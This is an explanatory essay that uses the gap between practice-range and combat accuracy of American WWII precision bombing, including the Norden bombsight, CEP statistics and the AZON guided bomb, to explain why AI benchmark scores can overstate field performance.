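# Why AI test scores overstate field performance: the precedent of precision bombing

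## What does a bombing accuracy figure or an AI benchmark score measure?

Precision bombing is the attempt to destroy a chosen installation, such as an oil refinery or an aircraft factory, by aiming at it instead of scattering bombs over the surrounding city. Before the Second World War, the US Army's air arm built its war plans on this idea, and its planners used crews' accuracy on practice ranges to estimate how many bombers they would need. In combat, the bombs fell several times farther from their targets. People who buy, regulate or depend on artificial intelligence (AI) systems now have to make the same kind of inference. They have to use the scores that developers publish from controlled tests to guess at field performance, meaning how well a system does its job in real use, across every case its users send it.

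### Precision bombing and the bombsight

The doctrine came out of the Air Corps Tactical School, the Army's school for air officers at Maxwell Field, Alabama. Instructors there argued that the parts of a modern economy depend on one another, so massed air strikes on a few critical points (railroads, refineries, electric power, water supply) would leave an enemy unable to supply its armies. The bombers were to fly high, in daylight and without fighter escort. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Tactical School* (2003), the doctrine "had no basis in practical experience". The school did have results from practice bombing, in which the best bombardiers did well in good weather against huge bull's-eyes on the ground (Correll, *Daylight Precision Bombing*, 2008). In 1941 four of the school's leading advocates of the doctrine used training data to draft an air war plan against Germany.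 A heavy bomber at 20,000 feet had a 1.2 percent chance of hitting a target 100 feet square, so they estimated that a 90 percent chance of destroying it would take about 220 bombers.

A bomb does not fall straight down. It leaves the aircraft with the aircraft's forward speed, air resistance makes it lag behind, and the bombardier therefore has to release it well short of the target. A bombsight works out where. The Army Air Forces Board's *Handbook for Bombardiers* (1944) gives the arithmetic:

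actual range = (time of fall × ground speed) − trail

tan(dropping angle) = actual range ÷ altitude

Actual range is the horizontal distance the bomb covers, and trail is how far behind the aircraft it lands. The dropping angle is the angle between the vertical and the line to the target at the correct moment of release. In an example Correll takes from the historian Stephen McFarland, a B-17 bomber at 23,000 feet and 160 miles per hour had to release its bomb 8,875 feet before the target, a dropping angle of about 21 degrees. The bomb then fell for 38 seconds. An error of two miles per hour in speed and 25 feet in altitude moved the impact by 115 feet.

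The Norden bombsight, which the engineer Carl Norden developed for the Navy and the Army later adopted, solved this problem mechanically during the approach. The bombardier first leveled its gyroscope, which kept the telescope steady, and set the trail for the type of bomb. The other inputs were wind direction, airspeed and altitude, according to the National Museum of the USAF's *Norden M-9 Bombsight*. After the bombardier found the target in the telescope and engaged the computer, the mechanism turned a prism to keep the target in view. If the crosshairs drifted, the bombardier adjusted the knobs until they stayed on the target, which gave the sight the aircraft's true ground speed. A link to the autopilot steered the aircraft. One pointer on a scale marked the current line of sight and another marked the computed dropping angle; when the two met, the bombs released automatically, according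 to the San Diego Air and Space Museum's *Norden Bombsight*. The method worked only if the aircraft held its speed and height, the wind stayed steady, and the crosshairs were on the right building.

Some of the numbers inside the sight, including the handbook's "ballistic coefficient", came from a proving ground, a range where engineers test weapons under controlled conditions. The coefficient measures how easily a given bomb cuts through the air. The Navy also tested the Norden itself at its proving ground in Dahlgren, Virginia. Gates, in *The Norden Bombsight and the U.S. Naval Proving Ground*, describes how the staff tested components on the bench, dropped bombs from the air, and listed 33 pages of deficiencies in the 1931 prototypes of the wartime model. Later they calibrated production sights before the services accepted them. The Army's equivalent proving ground, at Eglin Field in Florida,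 dates to May 1941, according to the Air Force Test Center.

Controlled conditions suit that work, because cloud and gunfire would make it harder for an engineer to tell whether a gyroscope sticks. But a bombing range that works well for finding such faults may be a poor guide to results over a defended city.

### From error to hits

The aiming point is the spot on the ground that the bombardier means to hit. Analysts measure the distance from there to each impact and summarize the distances as one number, usually in one of two ways. The circular error probable (CEP) is the median miss, the radius around the aiming point within which half the bombs fall. The average circular error is the mean miss. Writers often mix up the two. Correll gives 1,200 feet for 1943 as an average circular error, while the San Diego Air and Space Museum gives the same figure as a CEP. Gallagher (1969), in *Some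 Remarks on Circular Probable Error and Other Statistics of Two-Dimensional Distributions*, also found that some analysts drew the circle around the middle of the bomb pattern instead of the target, and that a reader "often really does not know what is meant".

Suppose that errors along the flight path and across it are independent, follow the same bell-shaped normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and center on the aiming point. Under those assumptions, Webb (2012), in *Circular Probable Error for Circular and Noncircular Gaussian Impacts*, uses the Rayleigh distribution, by which the chance of a bomb landing within radius r is 1 − e^(−r²/2σ²). Setting that chance to one half gives CEP = σ√(2 ln 2), or about 1.1774σ. Putting the CEP in place of σ then gives a formula that needs only one measured number:

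P(r) = 1 − 2^(−(r/CEP)²)

The average circular error in this ideal case is only about 6 percent larger than the CEP, so confusing them does little harm. Take a target with a radius of 100 feet, about the footprint of one large building:

| CEP (feet) | Share of bombs that hit | Bombs for a 90% chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 15.9% | 14 |
| 400 | 4.2% | 54 |
| 800 | 1.1% | 213 |
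| 1,200 | 0.5% | 479 |

Against a small target, the share of hits falls with the square of the CEP, so tripling the CEP from 400 to 1,200 feet cuts hits roughly ninefold. The last column treats every bomb as an independent shot, which makes the bombing look more effective than it was. When a whole formation dropped on its leader's signal, as American crews came to do, every aircraft shared the leader's error.

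Planners used calculations of this kind to decide how large an air force to build. The American plan of 1942, *A.W.P.D.-42, Requirements for Air Ascendancy, Tab C, Bombing Accuracy*, assumes an average circular error of 1,000 feet. The planners chose that figure by judgment, after weighing the "obviously wild shots" against the close hits in early missions, whose average errors ran from 390 to 2,890 feet. They allotted 1,728 bombs to a power station at Goldenberg and expected 19 to hit the turbine house. If they had assumed twice the error, they would have needed about four times as many bombs.

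### Where the formula breaks down

Bombs can cluster tightly around the wrong spot. Gates reports that in the final Dahlgren test of 1925, 18 bombs dropped from 3,000 feet had an average impact point 9 feet short of the target and 187 feet to the right. Statisticians call such an offset bias. If the center of the pattern lies one CEP from the aiming point (with the CEP measured around the pattern's own center), hits on a small target fall by about half. Gallagher points out that neither the median miss nor the mean miss reveals bias. This matters because a systematic offset usually has a cause that someone can fix.

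Some misses, called gross errors, are so large that analysts treat them as a different kind of failure and often leave them out of the average. For example, a bell curve around the aiming point does not describe a bomb carefully aimed at the wrong town. The 2d Bombardment Division's *Target: Victory* (1944), a bulletin for American bomber crews in England, named personnel error as the most common cause of gross errors: crews attacked the wrong target, misread their maps, or let formations get in each other's way on the bomb run. Mechanical faults in the lead aircraft caused many others.

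These misses raise the mean much more than the median. Gallagher lists five errors of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 500; the median is 3 and the mean is 102. In a more realistic hypothetical case, four attacks in five have a CEP of 400 feet and the fifth lands five miles away. The CEP over all the bombs rises only to about 476 feet, while the average circular error rises from 426 feet to more than 5,600. Using 476 feet in the formula would give 95 percent of the bombs within 1,000 feet of the aiming point, when the true share would be 79 percent.

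Published figures can fail the same check. Correll writes that the 1943 average error of 1,200 feet meant that 16 percent of bombs fell within 1,000 feet. The formula gives 38 percent if the 1,200 feet is a CEP and 42 percent if it is a mean. Including gross errors in the average cannot explain the gap, because that would make the true share higher than the formula's. The mismatch could arise if the bomb pattern was centered well away from the aiming point, or if analysts computed the two figures from different sets of attacks.

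The denominator of a success rate is the set of attempts it counts, and honest people can choose different sets. The 2d Bombardment Division scored only visual attacks, leaving out radar attacks and attacks on "targets of opportunity", which crews chose in flight. The division noted in its bulletin that another office's percentages averaged nearly 5 percent higher because that office excluded more attacks.

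### Benchmarks and harnesses

The AI counterpart of a practice range is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. A benchmark might consist of 500 faulty computer programs. The system receives each program with a description of the fault and writes a repair. A script then runs the repaired programs, and the score is the percentage that work. Every system gets the same tasks and is graded the same way, so a clear difference between two scores reflects a difference between the systems. Chance still affects the results, and can move a score of 60 percent on 500 tasks by about four points either way.

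To run such a test on a model, someone has to write the prompts, supply the tools for opening and running files, and decide how many retries and how much computing to allow. This setup is called the harness, and it can change the score a lot. If a model repairs a certain fault on 40 percent of independent tries, a harness that allows five tries and counts any success will record a success 92 percent of the time. The relevant figure for a customer is still 40 percent unless the customer can tell a good repair from a bad one.

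As with the bomber crews' accuracy figures, a benchmark score depends on which attempts are counted. A system that repairs 300 of the 500 programs scores 60 percent. If the testers drop 50 failed tasks on which the software around the model crashed, the same run scores 67 percent. Dropping those tasks may be reasonable if the testers want to measure what the model can do, but a user still gets no repair when that software crashes.

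A score per task can also be an indirect measure of the outcome people care about, much as a CEP is an indirect measure of hits on a building. Suppose a job has 20 steps that must all go right, and errors on different steps are independent. A system that gets each step right 95 percent of the time finishes the job correctly 36 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it finishes correctly 82 percent of the time.

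External validation means that people other than a system's developer test it on cases the developer did not choose. A hospital does this when it runs a vendor's diagnostic software on data from its own past patients and compares the output with their confirmed diagnoses. An outside laboratory that reruns the vendor's own test set can catch a false score, but it learns little about how the software would do on other patients.

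### Results with conditions attached

A CEP and a benchmark score each describe a result under specific conditions over a set of attempts. Bombing schools recorded those conditions. The National Museum of the USAF's *Bombing as a Manpower Problem* reports that, to move up a level, a student had to drop about 100 practice bombs from 12,000 feet with an average circular error of no more than 230 feet. That figure applies only to that altitude. In 1940 the average Air Corps bombardier missed by 400 feet from 15,000 feet. The Navy's specification let the permitted miss grow in proportion to height, and by that rule 400 feet becomes 560 feet at 21,000 feet, the average height of American attacks from England. If both misses are taken as CEPs, the added height cuts hits on the 100-foot target from 4.2 to 2.2 percent, before accounting for weather or enemy action.

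People can easily repeat an accuracy figure without the conditions under which it was measured. In the same year, Correll notes, the president of Norden's company said that a 15-foot square was not "a very difficult target to hit" from 30,000 feet.

Systems may do better on tests than in the field partly because test conditions are easier: testers work with clear skies and painted circles, or with tidy, well-specified tasks. If that is the main cause, a test that reproduces field conditions should give a result close to the field result. Reporting incentives may also contribute. A bomber group that wants credit or a company that wants customers can pick the best run, the most favorable statistic and the smallest denominator without falsifying anything. In that case, the published number should be higher than the full records of the same trials show. The gap may also last because there is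 no post-hoc audit, an independent check, after use, of what a system achieved against what its owners claimed. Without audits, optimistic numbers should go uncorrected for a long time, then drop soon after outsiders obtain the photographs or logs. These explanations can all be true at once, and each must also account for the cases in which a system did as well in the field as on the test, or better.

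## How far did American bombing fall short of its test results?

Prewar practice scores imply that about 90 percent of American bombs should have landed within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. That estimate scales the 1940 practice average to an attack from 21,000 feet and assumes a normal distribution of misses. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey, which the Secretary of War set up to study the bombing's results, reported in its *Summary Report (European War)* (1945) that only about 20 percent of the bombs aimed at precision targets in Europe fell that close. Other figures for the same bombers range from under 6 percent to 70 percent, mainly because their compilers counted different bombs.

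### Claims and scores before the war

Theodore Barth, the president of Norden's company, claimed in 1940 that a bombardier could hit a 15-foot square from 30,000 feet if he had the M-4 bombsight connected to an autopilot. That was twice the usual height for practice bombing. Scaled to 30,000 feet, that year's practice scores give an average miss of about 800 feet. If half the bombs fell within 800 feet of the square's center, roughly one in 13,000 would hit the square.

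Two crews later used the Norden in daylight from about that height to drop the atomic bombs. Correll reports that the Hiroshima bomb, released from 30,700 feet, exploded 800 feet from its aiming point, measured along the ground, and that the Nagasaki bomb, released from 31,000 feet, missed by 1,500 feet. Two drops cannot establish an average, but these misses are much closer to the practice scores than to Barth's claim.

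The Norden's trials gave far better results than ordinary practice did, though accounts of them differ. In 1931 Navy testers measured a CEP of 35 feet from 4,000 feet with the prototype of the wartime model. A series of 80 bomb runs from greater heights gave 75 feet. Writers also quote a CEP of 150 feet for prewar testing in general, usually without an altitude. These figures may be compatible, since 35 feet from 4,000 feet scales to about 130 feet from 15,000. If so, the average bombardier in 1940 missed by about three times as much as the testers would have from the same height, even though neither was under fire. A good part of the loss in accuracy would then have occurred before the war, between testing and ordinary practice.

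Public demonstrations showed the best crews on the easiest targets. In April 1939 George Pirie, the British air attaché in Washington, watched a B-17 at 12,000 feet put six bombs on the painted outline of a battleship at Fort Benning, Georgia. A dozen smaller bombers then dropped most of their bombs inside a square 600 yards on a side. That square has nearly the same area as the circle 1,000 feet in radius that the air forces later used as the "target area" when scoring combat attacks. In the war in Europe, about a fifth of the bombs fell inside that circle. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey traced the popular talk of "pickle barrel" bombing to this kind of flying, by a limited number of highly trained crews under range conditions.

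### What the planners assumed

The officers who planned the air war assumed much lower accuracy than Barth claimed. Their 1941 plan, AWPD-1, put the chance of hitting a 100-foot square from 20,000 feet at 1.2 percent, which corresponds to a CEP of about 430 feet. The 1940 practice average scales to about 530 feet at the same height, so the planners' data probably came from somewhat better crews.

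The planners also knew that combat would increase the error. *Victory Plan (Part B)*, which contains the text of AWPD-1, compares British bombardiers' scores on the range with the results of 15 British attacks on one target. The planners deduced that the error in operations was 2.25 or 2.5 times the error on the range (the typescript is hard to read here), with antiaircraft fire, fighters, darkness, bad weather and camouflage all contributing. They admitted having "only a smattering of facts". Multiplying 430 feet by either factor gives about 960 to 1,070 feet, very close to what the next plan assumed a year later from American combat results.

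The number of independent tries, n, that gives a 90 percent chance of at least one hit follows from the chance p of a hit on each try:

n = ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − p)

At 1.2 percent, n is about 190, but Correll reports that the 1941 plan's figure was 220 bombers, each carrying several bombs. A likely explanation is that the planners cautiously counted each aircraft as one try, however many bombs it carried, because bombs released together share the bombardier's aiming error. The 1942 planners added 15 percent to each target's theoretical requirement to cover aircraft that were shot down or failed to find the target. Adding 15 percent to 190 gives about 220. The match is suggestive, but the 15 percent rule comes from the later plan, and the 1941 planners may have reached their number another way.

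The figure of 220 does not seem to include the extra error in combat. If the error is 2.25 times as large, the same calculation gives about 970 tries.

By the summer of 1942 the planners had a few American missions to work from. *A.W.P.D.-42 Requirements for Air Ascendancy* assumed an error of 1,000 feet from a height of 20,000 feet, about 1.5 times the target-practice error of the units going to Europe. Those units must therefore have been missing by about 670 feet in practice, which is worse than the 530 feet implied by the 1940 scores. The assumed combat error was nearly double the 1940 figure, and the ratio of 1.5 makes combat look fairly close to practice partly because practice scores had worsened since then.

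The planners expected accuracy to improve, because the 97th Bombardment Group, which had flown the missions, was "ill-trained" by the standards of other heavy bomber units and its bombardiers had had little chance to practice. Even so, the planners based their requirements on combat results alone, without assuming any improvement. That was prudent, since the average error in 1943 was 1,200 feet.

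Hitting the target takes about five times as many bombs with combat data as with practice data. If the 1,000-foot combat figure is a CEP, each bomb has about a 0.22 percent chance of hitting the 100-foot square, and a 90 percent chance of at least one hit takes about 1,040 bombs, compared with 190 from the practice data. If the figure is a mean, as the planners' wording suggests, it takes about 920.

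One hit was rarely enough to destroy a target. The 1941 plan, AWPD-1, described a typical German power station as covering 500 by 300 feet, and cited a British estimate that 17 hits in that area would guarantee its destruction. If bombs are aimed at the center, getting 17 hits takes about 105 bombs on average with a CEP of 430 feet, and about 525 with a CEP of 1,000 feet. AWPD-1 listed 50 power stations among its 154 targets and assigned them 32 of its 98 bomber groups.

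The plan's total force was still too small. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Prescient Planners of AWPD-1* compares the plan's more than 63,000 aircraft with the more than 231,000 that the Army Air Forces had bought by the end of the war. But the difference is a poor measure of the error in the accuracy assumption, because both totals include trainers, transports and fighters, and the purchases served every theater.

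### Results in combat

The main American bomber force in England was the Eighth Air Force. *An Eighth Air Force Bombardier Looks Back at Operations Analysis* reports that the share of the force's bombs falling within 1,000 feet of the assigned aiming point rose from less than 15 percent in October 1942 to more than 60 percent in October 1944. Correll gives 16 percent for 1943 and up to 60 percent by 1945, when the Eighth was flying much lower. The highest monthly figure in the Survey's summary is 70 percent, for February 1945.

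For the war as a whole, Correll reports that the Eighth put 31.8 percent of its bombs within 1,000 feet, from an average height of 21,000 feet. The Fifteenth Air Force in Italy put 30.78 percent within that distance from 20,500 feet. The Twentieth Air Force, which bombed Japan with B-29s, did no better than the Eighth, with 31 percent, even though it flew at an average of only about 16,500 feet.

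The Eighth's report on its accuracy in late 1944 and the Survey's separate volume on bombing accuracy give more detailed numbers. *B-29 high altitude accuracy*, a thread on an aviation-history forum, quotes from both. One contributor used the Survey's figures on tonnage, visibility and accuracy to calculate that just under 6 percent of the Eighth's whole bomb load in the last four months of 1944 fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point.

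| Force and period | Share within 1,000 feet | Bombs counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eighth, 1943 | 16% | Not specified | Correll |
| Eighth, B-17s, 1944 | 37.3% | Good visibility, 21,000–23,900 feet, without mission failures or targets of opportunity | *B-29 high altitude accuracy* |
| Eighth, September–December 1944 | 0.2% | Aimed by radar through heavy cloud | *B-29 high altitude accuracy* |
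| Eighth, September–December 1944 | Just under 6% | The whole bomb load | *B-29 high altitude accuracy* |
| Best month, February 1945 | 70% | Not specified | U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey |
| European war | About 20% | Aimed at precision targets | U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey |
| Eighth, Fifteenth and Twentieth, whole war | About 31% each | Described as visual and radar precision bombing by day | Correll |

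The figures for good visibility allow the fairest comparison with the practice range, because they hold weather and height roughly constant. From 15,000 to 17,900 feet, the Eighth's B-17s put 55.7 percent of their bombs within 1,000 feet, whereas the 1940 practice scores imply about 97 percent at that height. If misses follow a circular normal distribution, 55.7 percent corresponds to a CEP of about 920 feet, against 440 feet in practice. From 21,000 to 23,900 feet, the CEP was about 1,220 feet, against 600 in practice. So in clear weather, on attacks that had not failed outright, crews missed by about twice as much as they had on the range before the war. The rest of the shortfall came from cloud, failed missions and bombs dropped on the wrong target.

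### How the choice of bombs moves the percentage

The Eighth Air Force's accuracy report for September and October 1944 shows how much the accuracy rate depends on which attacks are counted. It covers 727 visual attacks by formations of 9 to 14 aircraft whose bombs fell close together. Analysts classed 189 as normal, meaning that the center of the bomb pattern lay within 3,000 feet of the assigned point. Another 57 were gross errors or attacks on targets of opportunity. A further 271 were part of missions that failed, mostly because of weather, and in which the force as a whole achieved almost no accuracy. The analysts could not appraise the remaining 210.

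In the normal attacks, 48 to 50 percent of the bombs fell within 1,000 feet. Adding the gross errors and targets of opportunity lowers the share to 37.6 percent. Counting the failed missions too lowers it to about 18 percent, assuming that none of their bombs fell within 1,000 feet and that every formation dropped a similar load. None of these figures involves a false measurement. The "more than 60 percent" for October 1944 is higher than any of them, so it must come from a narrower choice of attacks or a different method of counting.

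However, all of those attacks were visual, and more than two-thirds of the Eighth's formations in those two months bombed with the help of radar. If all radar bombing was as inaccurate as radar bombing through heavy cloud, and the other visual attacks matched the 18 percent given above, the overall share falls to about 6 percent. That is close to the forum contributor's result for September to December. The agreement gives some support to that result, which otherwise rests on one enthusiast's spreadsheet, though both calculations use the Eighth's own scoring.

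The whole-war figure of about 31 percent probably leaves out much of the radar bombing too. Correll describes it as covering both visual and radar attacks, but it is close to what the Eighth's B-17s achieved from similar heights in good visibility. In the last four months of 1944, the Eighth dropped 35 percent of its bombs by radar through heavy cloud, and only 0.2 percent of those landed within 1,000 feet. An average that included many such attacks would probably have fallen below 30 percent.

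The Survey's 20 percent is harder to interpret because it is well above the 6 percent for late 1944, when the Eighth dropped very large numbers of bombs. The phrase "precision targets" may exclude many of the attacks made through cloud, or better months may have raised the average. The Survey's figure is still the most useful of these numbers for judging the prewar doctrine, which concerned precision targets.

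Even the cautious plan of 1942 greatly underestimated the number of bombs needed. An average error of 1,000 feet implies that about 54 percent of bombs land within 1,000 feet. Suppose instead that 20 percent do. If all the bombs follow a single normal distribution, its CEP is about 1,760 feet, and a 90 percent chance of hitting the 100-foot square takes about 3,200 bombs. If 40 percent of the bombs have a CEP of 1,000 feet and the rest go completely astray, it takes about 2,600. Both figures are at least two and a half times the 1942 estimate and more than thirteen times the 190 bombs that practice data had suggested.

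The gap was even wider for radar bombing. *The Oxford Experiment in H2X Radar Bombing* describes a trial by G. B. Price, of the Eighth's operational research section, to measure the inherent accuracy of the H2X radar set. Two combat aircraft and their crews simulated attacks on two targets in Oxford. Over 285 runs, lone aircraft had an average circular error of 0.85 miles. In later runs against targets in Nottinghamshire, early in 1945, the average was 1.25 miles. Assuming a normal spread, about 66 percent of bombs would land within a mile of the aiming point with the Oxford error, and about 40 percent with the Nottinghamshire error. In combat through heavy cloud in late 1944, 5.6 percent did. The equipment was the same type, but the trials involved single aircraft over friendly country.

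### The 1,200-foot error and the 16 percent

The figures for 1943 still don't match. Under a normal spread, a CEP of 1,200 feet would put 38 percent of bombs within 1,000 feet, but the figure given is 16 percent. That would require a CEP of about 2,000 feet.

A departure from the bell curve does not seem to explain the formula's error. In the normal attacks of September and October 1944, formations of 12 to 14 aircraft had a circular error of 1,020 feet. They put 20 percent of their bombs within 500 feet, 48 percent within 1,000 and 83 percent within 2,000. With 1,020 feet as the CEP, the formula predicts 15, 49 and 93 percent. More bombs landed close to the target, and more landed far from it, than a bell curve predicts, but at 1,000 feet the difference is only one percentage point. If the bombs in the 1943 attacks were spread in a similar way, the formula should not have been wrong by 22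 percentage points at that distance.

Gross errors could better explain the mismatch if analysts left them out of the average error but counted them in the percentage. From October 1943 to January 1944, the Eighth's bomb wings put between 11.3 and 32.3 percent of all their bombs within 1,000 feet. When analysts excluded gross errors and targets without an assigned aiming point, the range rose to between 17.4 and 39.6 percent. If almost none of the excluded bombs landed within 1,000 feet, they made up between 6 and 35 percent of each wing's total. They would have to make up 58 percent to reduce 38 percent to 16. On these numbers, excluding gross errors can explain only part of the mismatch.

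The rest may come from what the analysts measured. They classed attacks by the distance from the aiming point to the center of the bomb pattern. If the 1,200 feet describes pattern centers, it leaves out the scatter of individual bombs around each center, which the percentage includes. If a third of the bombs were gross errors, and half the bombs in the remaining attacks fell within about 1,050 feet of the center of their own pattern, the share within 1,000 feet of the aiming point would be 16 percent. The patterns would have to be looser than those the Eighth achieved in late 1944, when a typical one measured about 1,800 by 1,650 feet.

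The Eighth Air Force's 1943 report appears to have included an "All Missions" measure. One forum contributor reads it as the share of all bombs dropped on enemy territory that landed near their assigned aiming points, whatever the weather, with bombs dropped on targets of opportunity counted as misses. The 16 percent looks like this kind of measure, while the 1,200 feet looks like an average over attacks that went well enough to be measured.

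## Why did bombs miss by more in combat than in practice?

Wind, gunfire and the need to fly in formation helped double the ordinary aiming error in clear weather. In many other attacks, cloud or a mistaken landmark kept crews from aiming properly at the right target. The most detailed evidence on how combat itself affected accuracy concerns the AZON, a bomb that the bombardier steered by radio as it fell. Investigators later compared AZON crews' training scores with results from three theaters of war.

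### Speed, height and wind

Small measurement errors lead to large misses because a bomb falls for so long. In an example Correll takes from McFarland, errors of two miles per hour in speed and 25 feet in altitude moved the impact by 115 feet. The speed error caused nearly all of that, since two miles per hour is about 2.9 feet per second, or 111 feet over a 38-second fall. A bombardier who had the speed wrong by five miles per hour would miss by about 280 feet, even if everything else were perfect.

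The Norden bombsight needed a period of steady flight with the target in view before it could give the true ground speed. Crews had time for this on a practice range. In combat they often had less time, because cloud hid the target until late or the pilot wanted to fly straight as briefly as possible.

American bombers attacked from greater heights than in practice mainly because of German anti-aircraft fire, or flak, and the added height enlarged every aiming error. Even at their average of 21,000 feet, they were within range of the most common German heavy gun, which was effective up to about 26,000 feet. Gregory, who had headed the section of the Eighth Air Force that analyzed flak, listed other drawbacks of height in *Headaches of Strategic Bombing* (1946). Bombers carried less, their engines failed more often, and pilots found it harder to hold formation because control surfaces work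 less well in thin air.

A crosswind makes an aircraft drift, so the bombardier has to correct for the angle between the aircraft's heading and its path over the ground. Gregory reported that wartime sights could correct for 25 to 30 degrees of drift, but that bombardiers preferred no more than eight to ten because large corrections usually went with poor accuracy. At an airspeed of 250 miles per hour, a crosswind of 125 miles per hour requires the full 30-degree correction. Winds over European targets commonly exceeded 50 miles per hour at about 25,000 feet and occasionally exceeded 100.

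Over Japan, B-29 crews at the same height frequently met winds of 100 to 200 miles per hour from the jet stream, a band of fast wind high in the atmosphere. Correll reports that it could add as much as 250 miles per hour to an aircraft's speed over the ground. Bombers flying with the wind crossed the target too fast for the Norden to compensate, while those flying against it moved so slowly that gunners could hardly miss them. A strong enough crosswind also exceeded the sight's limit. Practice from 12,000 or 15,000 feet could not have revealed the problem, because these winds blew above 25,000 feet.

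The weather over Japan also allowed visual bombing on only about four days a month. In March 1945 Curtis LeMay, who commanded the B-29s, sent them over Tokyo at night, at 4,000 to 9,200 feet, to burn the city instead of aiming at specific factories. The raid killed about 84,000 people.

### Cloud, smoke and the wrong target

Gregory judged that cloud covering four-tenths of the ground could nullify an entire mission. Visual bombing went best when crews could see at least six miles at the target. Crews also preferred to have the sun behind them, because a poorly lit target is hard to identify and keep in the sight. In combat they could also face smoke screens and flak, which were absent on the practice range. The best approach through a smoke screen was along the surface wind, where the bombardier could look between the plumes. Flak analysts preferred a heading based on where the guns stood.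 Planners had to compromise because the best headings for sun, smoke and flak could all differ.

Crews could also bomb through cloud by radar, but far less accurately. *The Reich Wreckers* (Westgate, 1998) cites the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's finding that crews in good visibility put 150 times as many bombs within 1,000 feet of the aiming point as crews using H2X radar. On the same measure, visual bombing was six times as good as two systems that relied on radio beacons on the ground. The air forces used radar anyway because it let them fly on days when they would otherwise have stayed on the ground. Westgate cites McFarland's estimate that radar let the Americans drop an extra 195,000 tons of bombs.

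Poor visibility also raised the chance of bombing the wrong place. Gregory credited many successful missions to an alert bombardier who sighted the target through a gap in the clouds during an instrument approach. But a bombardier with only a few seconds to recognize a factory can easily choose the wrong one and aim accurately at it. That mistake is unlikely on a practice range, where the target is a painted white circle.

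### Anti-aircraft fire

Flak damaged about a quarter of the attacking American heavy bombers between mid-1943 and September 1944, according to *Flak versus Heavy Bombers* (1946), an article in a journal for Army gunners. The article reports that crews tried to reduce the risk by changing course by at least 20 degrees every 20 to 40 seconds until the bomb run began. They also changed altitude by at least 1,000 feet on the way in, turned onto the run as sharply as they could, and kept it short. These maneuvers left the bombardier less time to settle the sight.

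A 1941 British report estimated that enemy guns reduced bombing accuracy by a third. A study of the Eighth Air Force's bombing errors from May 1944 to February 1945 attributed almost 40 percent of them to the guns. If this means 40 percent of the average miss distance, the average miss without gunfire would have been 60 percent as large, so gunfire multiplied it by about 1.7. That would explain most of the twofold gap between practice and clear-weather combat, leaving a factor of only 1.2 for formation flying, haze and everything else.

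That calculation is rough because the 40 percent may refer to the number of bad attacks rather than the size of the misses, and because analysts could not observe how accurately the same crews would have bombed the same targets without defenses.

Attacks on bridges in the Mediterranean allow a more direct comparison because the type of target is the same. Fighter-bombers needed 30 bombs for each hit when they met little or no flak, and 150 when the flak was intense. For a small target, a fivefold fall in the hit rate corresponds to a miss about 2.2 times as large. Medium bombers destroyed 21 percent of the bridges they attacked without flak and 2 percent of those they attacked under it, while complete misses rose from 3 to 28 percent. The bridges themselves may explain part of the difference, since the Germans had reason to put their guns around the most important ones, and those may have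 been harder to destroy.

### Formations and new crews

Enemy fighters also reduced accuracy by forcing bombers to fly in large formations for mutual protection. The Eighth Air Force first bombed in groups of three aircraft. According to *Flak versus Heavy Bombers*, fighter attacks soon led it to use groups of six and then eighteen, before it settled on twelve in late 1943.

In late 1944, a formation's bombs typically fell across an area of 1,800 by 1,650 feet. If the formation's leader aimed perfectly and the bombs spread evenly over that area, about one in 300 would hit a 100-foot square, compared with one in 83 in the practice data behind the 1941 war plan. The width of the formation alone could therefore cut hits on a small target by nearly three-quarters. Turbulence from propellers also made it harder for following aircraft to hold their places, so planners stacked the parts of a formation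 at different heights or spaced them two minutes apart.

Many crews also went to war with less training than the prewar bombardiers whose scores the planners had studied. Westgate describes the 306th Bomb Group, one of the Eighth's first units. It started training in 1942 with three B-18s and an A-17, all older types than the B-17 it would fly in combat, and by July it still had only three B-17s. The group was so short of instructors that pilots with six hours' experience in the aircraft taught the others. In England, bad weather, crowded airspace and a lack of ranges limited further practice. In the group's records, 9 of its first 35 missions are rated good and 15 poor.

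### The AZON bomb

Anthony, Walker and DeSocio (1964), in *The Accuracy of the AZON Guided Bomb as Affected by Battle Conditions*, investigated whether combat had reduced bombardiers' skill. The U.S. Army's Human Engineering Laboratories paid for the work. AZON, short for "azimuth only", was an ordinary 1,000-pound bomb with a flare and a radio-controlled tail. The bombardier aimed it with the Norden sight, then watched the flare and pushed a small stick left or right to keep the bomb in line with the target. The stick could correct deflection, the sideways error, but not range, the error along the line of flight. The bomb therefore suited long, narrow targets, especially bridges with a straight stretch of railway leading up to them.

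AZON seemed ideal for the purpose because steering was a single simple task. Once the bomb had left the aircraft, the pilot did not even have to fly perfectly straight, so a worse result in combat should have reflected a change in the bombardier. The average errors changed as follows:

| Bomb and place | Range error (feet) | Deflection error (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bomb, proving ground | 169 | 186 |
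| Ordinary bomb, Italy | 950 | 780 |
| AZON, proving ground | 216 | 33 |
| AZON, Italy, steered one at a time | 1,600 | 605 |
| AZON, Italy, dropped and steered in groups | 1,400 | 702 |

The Italian figures come from a message General Ira Eaker sent in August 1944, after crews had dropped 316 AZONs on 14 missions. The message, as reproduced in the study, gives the deflection error of ordinary bombs as 730 feet, but the study's table gives 780. The size of the ordinary bombs' errors astonished Anthony and colleagues, who were not sure they believed the figures. Ordinary bombing had become 5.6 times worse in range and 4.2 times worse in deflection, while AZON had become 7.4 and 18 times worse, respectively.

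The factor of 18 mainly indicates that steering seldom worked. An unsteered AZON would have fallen roughly like an ordinary bomb, missing by about 780 feet, or 24 times the AZON's proving-ground error. If about three-quarters of the AZONs fell that way and the rest did as well as on the proving ground, the average miss would be about 605 feet, the figure in Eaker's message.

#### Which training bombs counted

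The training results looked excellent partly because they left out defective bombs. The first AZON squadron dropped 108 bombs in training, and 50 of them were defective. Of the other 58, 51 landed within 50 feet of the line, which the trainers reported as 88 percent. As a share of all 108 bombs, it was 47 percent. The next squadron's records show that 31 of 98 bombs were defective. Leaving out defective bombs makes sense when an instructor is judging whether students can steer, but a commander planning to destroy a bridge has to count them.

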